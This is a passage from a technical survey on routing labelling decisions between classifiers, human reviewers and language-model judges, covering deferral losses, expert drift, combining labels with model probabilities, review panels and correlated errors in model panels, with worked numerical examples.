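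Simulating reviewers by drawing votes also gives them all the same ability on any given item, and none of them gets tired, learns or tends to repeat particular mistakes. The Galaxy Zoo reviewer has the same limits, because the labels are anonymous and the "single volunteer" is in effect a different person for each galaxy.

Reviewers simulated from the same votes are interchangeable, so researchers who want a router to choose between them have to add differences. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) divided the CIFAR-10H votes for each image into three groups and drew each reviewer's answers from one group. They then added noise so that each reviewer was knowledgeable about only four of the ten classes. The reviewers' average accuracy fell to 44.5%, 44.3% and 43.2%. A person who was 95% accurate on four classes and guessed randomly on the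 other six would score about the same, while a real CIFAR-10H annotator is more than twice as accurate.

The deferral system reached 65.2% accuracy on deliberately degraded images, compared with 61.5% for a baseline that let the classifier label an image if its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise sent the image to a random reviewer. The deferral system was much better at choosing reviewers. They were right on 58% to 80% of the images it sent them, and on 35% to 43% of those the baseline sent them.

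The new method deferred about 95% of the images, while the baseline deferred 55%. The published figures imply that the baseline's classifier was right on about 88% of the images it kept. If its reviewers had matched the new method's average accuracy of 68% on the rest, the baseline would have been about 77% accurate overall. That estimate is optimistic if the low-confidence images are harder to send to the right reviewer. Still, the experiment gives much stronger evidence that the system learned which reviewer to ask than that it learned when to ask.

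### When reviewers have labelled only some of the items

Most of these losses need every reviewer's answer on every training item, which few organisations have. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, fill the gaps as part of training. Their method keeps a model of each reviewer and repeats two steps:

1. It estimates each missing answer as a set of probabilities, and estimates which reviewer, or the classifier, should decide each item.
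2. It retrains the reviewer models, the classifier and the router on the real answers and those estimates.

They compared this with a simple method that ignores reviewers who did not label an item. The scores below are accuracy averaged over all coverage levels. Chaoyang contains tissue images and MiceBone contains microscope images, both labeled by real experts.

| Dataset | Reviewers | No answers missing | 70% missing, simple method | 70% missing, new method |
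|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2, simulated | 75.4 | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 89.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone | 8 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 83.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the new method recovered nearly half of the performance lost to missing answers. On MiceBone, both methods did better with 70% of the answers missing than with none missing. Nguyen and colleagues explain that some experts performed differently on the training and test images. With complete data, the system favoured an expert who did best in training but worse in testing, whereas with fewer answers it happened to favour someone else. A router that relies on past accuracy can therefore choose the wrong expert even when no answers are missing.

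The researchers removed answers at random, but in a hospital the specialist may have labelled only the hard cases, which would make that doctor look less accurate than a colleague who saw the easy ones. They removed at most 70% of answers, far below the 98% missing in CIFAR-10H. The method also trains a model for each reviewer, which would take a lot of computation with thousands of reviewers, so the researchers suggest grouping people who answer alike.

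### Unequal costs and limited capacity

Mozannar and Sontag's general loss handles unequal errors by giving each possible action a weight, the highest cost of any action on that item minus the action's own cost:

loss = −Σ (c_max − cᵢ) ln qᵢ

In the moderation example, leaving up a hateful comment costs 5, deleting an acceptable one costs 1 and a review costs 0.05. Each action's weight is the highest cost for that comment minus the action's own cost. If a comment is hateful and the reviewer recognised it, the weights are 5 for "delete", 0 for "leave up" and 4.95 for "defer". If it is acceptable and the reviewer judged it correctly, they are 0 for "delete", 1 for "leave up" and 0.95 for "defer". Training therefore gives the hateful comment about five times as much weight, and gives a correct automatic decision slightly more weight than a correct review.

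Wilder and colleagues ran an experiment on the lymph-node slides that counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. They report that joint training helped more under this weighting, reducing loss by up to 10% for networks that had previously gained nothing from it. The average gains for their other method rose much less, from 1.8% to 1.9% for one network and from 4.5% to 5.1% for another. Many of the differences on this small dataset were not statistically significant.

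The rule also does not account for how many items each reviewer can handle, because it assigns each item separately to the reviewer most likely to be right. Suppose Ann would be right about one scan with probability 0.99 and about another with probability 0.95, while Ben's probabilities are 0.97 and 0.60. The rule sends both scans to Ann. If each doctor has time for only one, Ann should take the second scan, because Ben is much more likely to get that one wrong. The expected number of correct answers is then 1.92, compared with 1.59 if they swap.

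Nguyen and colleagues add a minimum and maximum share of the work for each reviewer and for the classifier. After each round of estimates, the method makes the smallest change that brings the average shares within those limits, and the router then learns from the changed estimates. On Chaoyang with three experts, one of whom was right 99% of the time, the results were:

| | Expert with 91% accuracy | Expert with 87% | Expert with 99% | Classifier | System accuracy |
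|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits for the experts | 16.5% | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.4% |
| Equal shares for the experts | 26.5% | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.4% |

The error rate rises from 2.6% to 3.7%, or about 40% more errors, though Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy small. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how well the best expert would work if given nearly half of all cases. They cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50. On MiceBone, equal shares improved accuracy because they stopped the system from relying on an expert who had seemed best only in training.

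These limits apply to averages during training, so a day with unusual cases could still overload someone. Many systems instead rank items by the benefit of a review and send the top ones to people. Nguyen and colleagues object that this requires seeing all the items before deciding where to send any of them. A platform can avoid that by using last week's items to set a threshold, provided this week's are similar.

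### When reviewers' accuracy changes

All of this training assumes that reviewers will perform as they did in the past. But *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* showed that some CIFAR-10H annotators became much less accurate within a 15-minute session. Dang and colleagues' method keeps learning while the system is in use and allows reviewers to join or leave. After each decision, it receives feedback only on whether the chosen answer was right, not on what the other reviewers would have said.

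A system with so little feedback has to try options that look worse, because otherwise it could not detect that a reviewer has improved. The method therefore sometimes chooses at random between assigning any of the classes and sending the item to any available reviewer. In the main experiments, the chance of a random choice was the smaller of 1/2 and 10/√t, where t is the number of items so far. The chance was 1/2 for the first 400 items, then fell to 10% by the 10,000th and about 3% by the 100,000th. That may be tolerable for sorting news stories, but a hospital could not let a system pick diagnoses at random, though it could restrict the random choices to which qualified doctor reviews a case.

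Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the total excess loss over T items, compared with the best single strategy for the whole period, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average excess per item therefore halves each time the number of items grows eightfold. But when reviewers change a lot, even the best single strategy may do poorly unless its input includes information that predicts the changes.

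Another experiment tested changing reviewers on 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated reviewers was always right about two categories and guessed on the others, but their areas of expertise gradually shifted. The first began with categories 1 and 2 and ended with 3 and 4. Throughout these shifts, the system kept sending stories to reviewers who knew the category. The CIFAR-10H experiment kept reviewers' accuracy and availability fixed, so it doesn't show whether the method can follow changes in real people.

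The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was right, but a biopsy result, for example, may take weeks. For a comment that people disagree about, the feedback would have to be another person's opinion, so a reviewer could appear to be getting worse just because contested comments had become more common.

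## What can reviewers add on items that divide people?

A deferral system uses either the classifier's answer or one reviewer's answer and discards the other. On a contested item, replacing the classifier's answer with the reviewer's often makes the result worse, because a single reviewer from the same pool as the annotators adds little to a model that already predicts their votes well. A system can instead combine the reviewer's label with the model's probabilities, ask several reviewers, or have experts discuss the item.

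### Combining a label with the model's probabilities

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, treat the reviewer's label as evidence about the correct class. They first estimate a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the reviewer gives each label to items of each true class. For a new item, they multiply the model's probability for each class by the chance that the reviewer would give this label if that class were correct. They then divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

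P(class j, given that the reviewer says i) = φᵢⱼmⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖmₖ

Here mⱼ is the model's probability for class j, and φᵢⱼ is the chance that the reviewer says i when the true class is j.

Suppose the model gives a photograph a 0.6 probability of being a cat and 0.4 of being a dog, and the reviewer says dog. This reviewer says dog for 90% of dogs and 15% of cats. Multiplying each probability by the rate at which the reviewer says dog gives 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for cat and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for dog. Dividing both by their sum, 0.45, gives updated probabilities of 0.2 for cat and 0.8 for dog.

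The reviewer is six times as likely to say "dog" when the animal is a dog as when it is a cat. Their answer therefore overturns the model's "cat" only if the model gives cat odds of less than six to one, which is a confidence below 6/7, or about 0.86. If the model had given cat 0.97, the combined answer would still be cat, at 0.84. Combining the answers this way helps on items like C in the earlier example, where a lone reviewer often overrules a classifier that is nearly always right.

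A reviewer could almost never change the result if the model were overconfident, so Kerrigan and colleagues first apply temperature scaling to the model's probabilities. The error rate of the model and reviewer combined approached the model's own as they made the model more overconfident, and approached the reviewer's when they made it underconfident.

The table gives their error rates for one network on each dataset. The "person" is one annotator's label, drawn at random for each image.

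| Dataset | Model alone | Person alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 6.10% | 4.62% | 2.85% |
| ImageNet-16H | 11.1% | 9.99% | 6.62% |

The combination made 38% fewer errors than the person on CIFAR-10H and 34% fewer on ImageNet-16H, even though the model was less accurate than the person on both. As few as ten images with known answers were enough to fit the method, because it starts by assuming that the reviewer is about as accurate as the classifier and adjusts from there. The method also needs the model's probabilities. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the model's top label, they got no useful combination on CIFAR-10H.

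Every image in this experiment had a human label, so coverage was zero, and these error rates can't fairly be compared with those of a system that sends only some images to review. The rule can still help identify reviews to skip. Asking the reviewer in the example about a photograph is pointless if the model's calibrated confidence in "cat" is above 0.86, because neither answer would change the decision.

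### Counting the same evidence twice

The rule assumes that, among items of the same true class, the reviewer's label is independent of the model's probabilities. For example, the reviewer must be no more likely to mislabel a photograph of a dog when the model gives "dog" a low probability. Kerrigan and colleagues doubt that this assumption holds exactly, but they found only a relatively weak dependence in their two datasets.

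The assumption is least plausible for contested items, since the same blur can mislead both the reviewer and the model. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when it fails. Suppose 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog are the best probabilities anyone could infer from the photograph, and the reviewer has seen only the same photograph. Then the reviewer's answer adds no information about the animal, and dog should stay at 0.4. The rule raises it to 0.8 because it counts the evidence in the photograph twice. The paper proves that the combined probabilities are always wrong in this situation if the reviewer's labels are informative in general.

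This error occurs because the confusion matrix averages over all items, most of which are easy. Suppose that on blurry photographs the reviewer says dog for 55% of dogs and 45% of cats. Dog would then get a probability of 0.22 / 0.49 = 0.45, and the answer would stay cat. Kerrigan and colleagues use one matrix for all images, but a developer with enough past reviews could estimate a separate one for items with high predicted disagreement.

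Nalisnick and colleagues tested the effect of shared information on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, using other models as simulated reviewers. When the reviewer knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, the combination of reviewer and classifier worked best with the best-calibrated classifier. When the reviewer was the same image network as the classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated one. With real people's votes on ImageNet-16H, the best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combination. Kerrigan and colleagues found that calibration can still be better than using a network's raw probabilities, but it doesn't correct for counting shared information twice.

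### How much people and models overlap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured how much the judgments of people and models overlap. They used 28,997 labels that 145 people gave to the noisy photographs in ImageNet-16H, along with the predictions of five image networks. Their statistical model gives every person and network a hidden score for each class and estimates how strongly those scores correlate. The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

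A second person tends to be unsure about the same images as the first. Combining one person's answer with a network's sometimes improved accuracy more than combining it with another person's, even when the network was less accurate than either person. Similarly, adding a person to a network could improve accuracy more than adding a second, more accurate network. On some images all six participants were right and confident while at most one of the five networks was right, and on others the networks did well while nearly all the people were wrong.

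Pairing a person with a network works only if the two have similar accuracy. When Steyvers and colleagues paired a person with AlexNet, an old and comparatively weak network, the pair did not always do better than two people.

Participants' confidence ratings can also help a system decide whether to trust the person or the network on a particular image. Using the ratings raised the combined accuracy of person and network from 73.8% to 74.8% on the noisiest images and from 92.8% to 93.3% on the least noisy. These gains are small, but a rating takes the reviewer very little time.

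Confidence ratings may help on some tasks but not others. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method that weights each answer by its confidence and works for any number of people and models. On the noisy photographs, teams of people and networks did equally well without the confidence weights. In another test, people and language models had to tell a neuroscience study's real abstract from a version with altered results. With the confidence weights, adding a person improved every team of models, even though the models were more accurate than people on average. Without the weights, adding a person did not reliably help.

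Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose Llama 2 models, released in 2023, that were only slightly better than the experts. They expect that a much better model could remove the benefit of adding a person, so the result may not hold for current models.

### When the reviewer knows something different

Combining the model's and the reviewer's judgments can help most when they have different information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which deferral wastes most of that information. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely conditions, A, B, C or D. The model has the vital signs, which narrow the diagnosis to A or C. The doctor has the patient's history, which narrows it to A or B. Each has to guess between two conditions, so each is right half the time, and no router that chooses between them in advance can do better. Using the vital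 signs and the history together identifies the condition as A.

Kerrigan and colleagues' rule would also find the answer here, even if the doctor guesses wrong. If the doctor says B, a deferral system would record B, but the rule would give A, because the model has already ruled out B and the doctor never says B when the condition is C.

The router has to decide whether to send an item to a reviewer before the reviewer has looked at it. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router without access to the reviewer's extra information generally can't match the best possible decisions, because it can use only the reviewer's average accuracy on items that look the same to the model. Combining the model's prediction with the reviewer's answer avoids this problem, because the answer already reflects what the reviewer knows.

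The example depends on having more than two classes. With two classes and a single label from the reviewer, the system can only follow that label or keep the model's answer. Given the accuracy of the model and of the reviewer on items of this kind, a router could choose between them and be right as often as a system that combines them. Combining would still give a more informative probability.

A result from Pugnana and colleagues fits this reasoning. They trained models to predict whether a patient was healthy, using about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked by at least three physicians for four conditions. Their simulated expert drew a finding for each condition from the physicians' votes and called the patient healthy if all four were negative. When the expert supplied only this healthy-or-not label, combining it with the image was no more accurate than deferral.

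They then gave the model the share of physicians who had reported each condition. At 10% coverage, this raised accuracy by up to about 5% over deferral, so the label distribution was more useful than a single label from the same people. But the shares came from several doctors, while the deferral system got only one simulated opinion. The new system also beat both the expert and the model alone only at 5% coverage or less, so it needed several doctors' opinions on nearly every X-ray.

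Their method does allow a limit on the number of questions. It estimates how much the reviewer's input would reduce the expected loss on each item and sends the reviewer only the items with the largest estimated reductions. This is the same idea as the deferral rule, except that this method compares the model alone with the model and reviewer together.

### Asking several reviewers

If a question has two possible answers and three reviewers are each right with probability a, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

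a³ + 3a²(1 − a)

The table compares panels of three and five.

| Accuracy of each reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 55% | 57.5% | 59.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

A panel improves accuracy least on the items that divide people most. A majority vote of three reviewers who are each 55% accurate is only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer, and it would take about 70 such reviewers to reach 80%. If most people make the same mistake, a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer, as in the last row.

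The gain in accuracy from using three reviewers instead of one is a(1 − a)(2a − 1), where a is each reviewer's accuracy. The gain is largest when a is about 79%, where it reaches 9.6 percentage points. If one review counts as 0.05 of an error, as in the four-item example, two extra reviews count as 0.10, which is always more than the gain.

Asking a third reviewer only when the first two disagree is cheaper than always asking three and gives the same result, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At 80% accuracy, this takes an average of 2.32 reviews per item, so the reviews after the first cost 0.066 and prevent 0.096 errors. At 55% accuracy, they cost about 0.075 and prevent only 0.025 errors.

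Shared mistakes reduce the gain further. Suppose three reviewers are each 80% accurate, but on half of the items they all rely on the same clue and give the same answer. Their majority is right 84.8% of the time, instead of the 89.6% it would reach if they always erred independently. Steyvers and colleagues found a high correlation between people, which suggests real panels often have this problem.

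Choosing the right experts can help more than adding experts. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* reports a method that selects a subset of five experts for each CIFAR-10H image. A majority vote of all the experts did not always give the best results. The method was 98.48% accurate with a network that was 96.29% accurate alone, and it was just as accurate with a network that was only 92.70% accurate, so much of the accuracy must have come from the experts' labels. These experts can't be five particular annotators, because each annotator labelled only 2% of the images.

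*PLACO* (2026) also studies which people to combine with a model. It simulates reviewers from the CIFAR-10H votes, with accuracies from 30% to 90%, and uses a classifier that is right on only 56.74% of the images. Almost any careful person would improve on that classifier, so the study is a poor guide to what reviewers would add to a good one.

### Choosing an expert and whether to combine

In *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) train a router that decides, for each item, whether to use the model alone, one expert's answer, or that expert's answer combined with the model's. With three experts, there are seven options. The system consults at most one expert per item.

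The router gives each option a probability, and the training loss is the average loss of the options, weighted by those probabilities. Because the experts are usually more accurate than the model, this loss alone would lead the router to consult one on nearly every item. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty when coverage is below a target:

penalty = β × max(0, target − average probability of using the model alone)²

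If the target is 0.6 and the average is 0.4, the penalty is 0.04β. The weight β grows during training, so the router first learns to make accurate choices and then faces a growing penalty for missing the target.

They also trained versions of the system without some of the options. The table gives accuracy averaged over all coverage levels. The scores for the older method come from an earlier version of the same paper (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

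| Method | Galaxy Zoo, simulated experts | MiceBone, eight real annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Older method that defers to one of several experts | 92.38 | 82.31 |
| New method without combining | 92.37 | 84.05 |
| New method without deferral | 92.80 | 84.45 |
| New method with all options | 93.57 | 85.27 |

Adding the option to combine the model's prediction with an expert's answer improved the new method by 1.2 points on both datasets. This is its whole advantage over the older method on Galaxy Zoo, but on MiceBone most of the advantage comes from other changes. Keeping the option to defer to an expert alone also helped, perhaps because a poor model prediction can make a good expert answer worse when the two are combined.

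In a test with simulated experts on CIFAR-100, going from two experts to three improved accuracy considerably, but adding up to 47 more made little difference. The first two were reliable on only about two-thirds of the groups of classes, and the third could cover the rest. Additional reviewers are much more useful when they know things the existing reviewers don't.

The method may be weakest on contested items because of how Zhang and colleagues prepare the training data. They assume no correct answers are available, so they estimate a consensus label for each item from the experts' votes and the classifier's predictions. They then drop every item whose consensus label has a confidence score of 0.5 or less. This probably removes many of the items that divide the experts most, so the router can't learn from them which experts to ask.

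### Having experts discuss the item

Steyvers and Kumar (2024) note in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that groups who deliberate can do better than any of their members, often because the members contribute different things. Discussion should therefore help most when the experts have noticed different evidence, and least when they have the same evidence but weigh it differently.

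In Krause and colleagues' study of retinal photographs, the specialists' majority vote missed about 12% of the cases that they graded as moderate or worse after discussion. Their individual results imply that the majority would have missed between 9% and 17% if the specialists had missed cases independently, so voting worked about as well as one could expect from independent reviewers. Because the group's final grades served as the truth, the 12% measures how often discussion changed the majority's answer on these cases, without establishing whether the changes were right.

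Discussion takes more time than voting because the experts have to discuss each item after reviewing it. Three reviewers who discuss every item they disagree on will discuss 48% of items if each is 80% accurate and 74% if each is 55% accurate, assuming two classes and independent mistakes. In the study of dividing cells in dog tumours, discussion produced almost the same dataset as a deciding vote by a third pathologist, so the extra time would have gained little there. A clinic could reserve discussion for cases in which a mistake would be serious and the experts can point to evidence.

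Exchanging reasons does not always produce agreement. When the VariErr NLI annotators reconsidered their labels after reading one another's explanations, only about a third of the labels beyond one per sentence pair disappeared. A live discussion might have removed more, through both persuasion and social pressure.

An adjudicated label doesn't show whether reviewers agreed because someone noticed a mistake or because someone gave in to a senior colleague. Reviewers should record their own labels before the discussion, and the system should store those labels and any remaining objections along with the final decision. Otherwise a case that still divides the experts will look the same as one they all found easy, and a router trained on the final labels will treat it as easy too.

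When people disagree because of their values, discussion can still settle the facts. Moderators who disagree about a comment can find out what a slang word means, who wrote the comment and what the platform's policy covers. If they agree on these facts and still disagree about whether the comment is offensive, more evidence won't resolve the disagreement. They may reach a consensus anyway, but a group with different views could reach the opposite one without either group making a factual error.

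The platform then needs a rule for whose judgement counts, such as a published policy or a vote by people from the affected community. Reviewers can apply that rule, explain the decision and tell the policy's writers when it doesn't cover a case. Reporting these gaps may be more useful than voting, because a clearer policy can settle many similar comments without panel review.

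## How are items routed when language models do the labelling?

A panel of language models costs far less than a panel of people. Many projects now have models label every item, or grade the output of other models, and pay people to check only some of the results. The spread of the labels then measures disagreement among models instead of among people.

### Which labels do people check?

In the most common arrangement, according to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on labelling historical documents, a model labels everything and a confidence score determines which labels go to a person. An early example, *CoAnnotating* (2023), divided the work between people and ChatGPT according to ChatGPT's uncertainty. When sorting news articles by topic, this could cut costs by about a third while matching human accuracy. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a second model estimates the chance that each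 of the first model's labels is wrong, and people check the likely errors until the budget runs out.

Confidence is less reliable for finding a classifier's errors when the classifier learns from a language model's labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate-speech classifiers trained on labels from people and from two language models. With human labels, 2% to 14% of a classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.90. The range was 11% to 30% with one language model's labels and 21% to 39% with the other's. A router that sent only predictions below 0.90 to human review could miss more than a third of the errors.

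Another common procedure is to have several models label each item. The system accepts the label if they agree and sends the item to a person if they disagree. *Double Triangle Annotation* shows reviewers both conflicting answers, because people who see a single suggestion tend to go along with it.

### The SynthAVE figures

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) gives unusually complete figures for a version of this procedure at Amazon. Each item pairs a product description with a claim about the product, and the claim is labelled correct, incorrect or unknown. For example, if the description says a laptop stand has a silver finish and doesn't mention its weight, a claim that the stand is silver is correct, a claim that it is black is incorrect, and a claim that it weighs 1.2 kg is unknown.

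An automatic process generated 12,726 items, each with a label. Models from seven companies then judged every item with three different prompts, which gave 21 votes per item. The majority vote matched the original label on 11,310 items (88.9%), and the system accepted those labels. On the other 1,416 (11.1%), the majority contradicted the original label, and an expert chose the final one. Many of the accepted items also had split votes, since all 21 votes were the same on only about 36% of all items.

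The original label was wrong on 946 of the 1,416 contested items, or 66.8%. To estimate the error rate among the accepted items, an expert checked 400 of them. The expert found no errors in 100 items with unanimous votes and 12 errors in 300 items with split votes. Unanimous items made up 40.8% of the accepted ones, so the estimated error rate was

0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4.0% = 2.37%

The error rate for the whole dataset is the average over accepted and contested items, weighted by their shares:

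before expert review: 0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%

after expert review: 0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 0% = 2.1%

The expert would have removed about 135 errors by checking 1,416 items at random. Choosing the items by disagreement removed about seven times as many.

The expert was needed because the models' majority label was often wrong on the contested items. The published counts imply that the majority was right on 786 of them (56%), the original label on 470 (33%) and neither on 160 (11%). Scarinci and colleagues also write that the panel is almost always right when it flags a label as incorrect. That can't be true if flagging a label means disagreeing with it, because the original label was correct on a third of the contested items.

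Unlike a comment that divides the public, these contested items usually have an answer that an expert can find by reading the description, such as whether it mentions the product's weight. A single reviewer may therefore be very accurate on items that confuse the models. But the zero in the second calculation assumes that the expert never makes a mistake. If the expert were wrong on 10% of the contested items, the final error rate would be 3.2%, and at 20% it would be 4.3%.

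A second expert relabelled the 400 accepted items and agreed with the first on 98.8% of them, but nobody relabelled the contested ones. The audit's figures are also inconsistent. The first expert reportedly overturned 12 of the majority's labels and the second five, so they must have differed on at least seven items, but the paper reports five differences. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous items is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%, which would add about one percentage point to the final figure.

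### When models make the same mistake

The procedure's main weakness is that a wrong label skips review if the models agree on it. Suppose two models each mislabel 10% of items that have two possible labels. The table shows what happens if their errors are independent and if they have a correlation of 0.36, the average between pairs of judges in SynthAVE.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
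|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81.0% | 84.2% |
| Models disagree, so a person reviews the item | 18.0% | 11.5% |
| Both models wrong, so the system accepts an error | 1.0% | 4.2% |

The correlated models let through four times as many errors, which even a perfect reviewer could not correct because they are never sent to review. A developer who looked only at agreement and review costs would still prefer these models, because they agree more often and need fewer reviews.

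Correlated errors also make a large panel less useful than it looks. If every pair of n judges has the same error correlation ρ, the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6

With ρ at 0.36, adding judges could never raise this above 1/0.36, or 2.8. Using different models helps more than rewording the question. In SynthAVE, three models from different companies with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one company's model with three prompts.

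### Do models agree where experts disagree?

In the image experiments, classifiers often agreed about photographs that divided people. Language models behave similarly when they judge scientific criticism. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to rate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 908 of these criticisms, two scientists independently judged whether the criticism was correct, how significant it was and whether it had enough evidence. Three language models then judged the same criticisms. The table shows how often each kind of pair agreed.

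| Question | Two experts | An expert and a model | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 81.5% to 87.9% | 88.8% to 92.0% |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 54.0% to 64.5% | 85.3% to 89.3% |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 85.3% to 93.3% | 90.9% to 93.3% |

The gap is widest on significance, which is largely a matter of judgement. If the percentages cover the same criticisms, any two of the models must have agreed on at least a quarter of the criticisms whose significance the experts disagreed about. A system that accepted a label whenever two models agreed would not send those criticisms to an expert.

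It isn't clear that sending these items to one expert would improve the labels. A model matched an expert's rating of significance about as often as another expert did, and Kim and colleagues can't tell whether the models' shared standard is closer to the truth than the experts' judgements. A journal might still want an editor to decide which criticisms matter, but it would need a way to find the ones that divide experts.

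A model could try to predict those cases directly. Kim and colleagues asked the models to place each criticism in one of ten classes based on the experts' joint verdict and whether they agreed. In one class, both experts consider the criticism correct but disagree about its significance. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right class 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%.

Always choosing the class in the example, which contained 32.8% of the criticisms, would have beaten two of the three models. Random guessing among the ten classes is a much weaker baseline, since it would be right 10% of the time. The best model learned something about where experts disagree, but not enough for a router to rely on it alone.

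GPT-5.4's errors suggest how a model can miss a disagreement between experts. In one case, it confidently rejected a criticism because the paper used a different formula from the one the reviewer had named. One expert agreed, but the other thought the reviewer's broader concern was valid. GPT-5.4 also accepted 13 criticisms that both experts had rejected. AI reviewers had written ten of them, typically in precise technical language. If such language misleads other models as easily, asking them for a second opinion would only confirm the mistake. The error analysis covered only GPT-5.4, so it can't show whether this happens.

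### JABER and the choice of the next check

When a system flags a possible shared error, it has to decide whether another check is worthwhile and who or what should do it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, begin with an annotator who picks the longer of two answers as the better one. Two language models then approve the choice. The label may be right, or the annotator and both models may simply favour long answers.

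At each step, JABER can:

- accept the current label
- ask another person or model to inspect it and answer pass or fail
- ask for a new label, which replaces the current one if they differ
- send the item to an arbitrator for a final decision
- leave the item unresolved.

JABER keeps a probability for every combination of two unknowns: whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is at work. The chance that an inspection passes the label is

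P(pass) = σ(w + d) if the label is right, or σ(−w + d) if it is wrong

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), w measures how informative the inspection is, and d is the shift caused by bias, which is zero if there is none. Suppose w is 1 and an active bias adds 2 in favour of the label. Suppose also that, before any inspection, the label has a 60% chance of being right and there is a 30% chance of bias.

| Label | Shared bias | Starting probability | Chance of passing |
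|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Right | Yes | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | No | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.12 | 0.73 |

After five consecutive passes, a system that ignores bias would give the label a 99.6% probability of being correct, while JABER would give it 90%. The cases in the first and last rows have the same chance of passing, so inspections cannot distinguish them. If the label is wrong and the bias is present, further inspections push the estimate that ignores bias towards 100%, while JABER's estimate settles at 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.12), or 78%.

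The difference can change the next action. Suppose a wrong label costs 80, and an arbitrator costs 5 and is right 99% of the time. At 90% certainty, accepting the label has an expected cost of 8, while arbitration costs 5 plus 1% of 80, or 5.8, so JABER would choose arbitration. The system that ignores bias would accept the label, because it would put the expected cost of accepting at about 0.4. If a wrong label cost only 20, JABER would accept it too, because accepting would have an expected cost of 2 and arbitration 5.2.

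A new label can also help if the bias affects relabelling differently from inspection. JABER compares such options by calculating their costs several steps ahead. For each possible result of a check, it finds the lowest cost of continuing, then adds the average of these costs to the cost of the check.

Yang and colleagues report that planning several steps ahead reduced total expected cost by 10.05% on average compared with planning a single step. In a simulation where errors had a high cost and labels had a 50% chance of being right, JABER accepted a wrong label on 4.5% of items, while a version that ignored bias did so on 15.2%. With a lower error cost, JABER sometimes accepted every label at once even though 30% were wrong, because checking them would have cost more than the errors it prevented.

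These simulations favour JABER, since its own model generated the results and it was given the strength of every bias. A developer would have to estimate those strengths, probably from items with known answers. Yang and colleagues also tested JABER with real language models on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims. JABER made no labelling errors and cost 17% less than the version that planned one step ahead. But the arbitrator in that test was another language model that retrieved evidence, so the result doesn't show how well JABER would use human reviewers.

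### Preference labels

A *preference label* records which of two answers someone considers better. Developers use these labels to train and evaluate language models. The labels often can't be checked against an outside fact, so a router has to determine whether a split vote comes from a bias, a close comparison or a real difference in taste.

Forcing annotators to choose can hide whether they have a preference. Suppose 60% choose answer A and 40% choose answer B. Everyone may have a preference, or half may see no difference and guess, while 35% prefer A and 15% prefer B. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices cannot separate these cases, and recommend letting annotators report a tie. The distinction matters for routing because a reviewer has little to add when two answers are equally good, whereas a strong split may call for a decision about whose preferences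 the system should follow.

Language models also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. BayesJudge measures this by showing each pair of answers in both orders. Suppose a model's log-odds for answer A over answer B (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's) are 2.0 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The average, 1.2, reflects the model's preference for A, and half the difference, 0.8, reflects the effect of position. The models in the experiments gave only their choices, not their log-odds, so BayesJudge estimates the position effect from many pairs.

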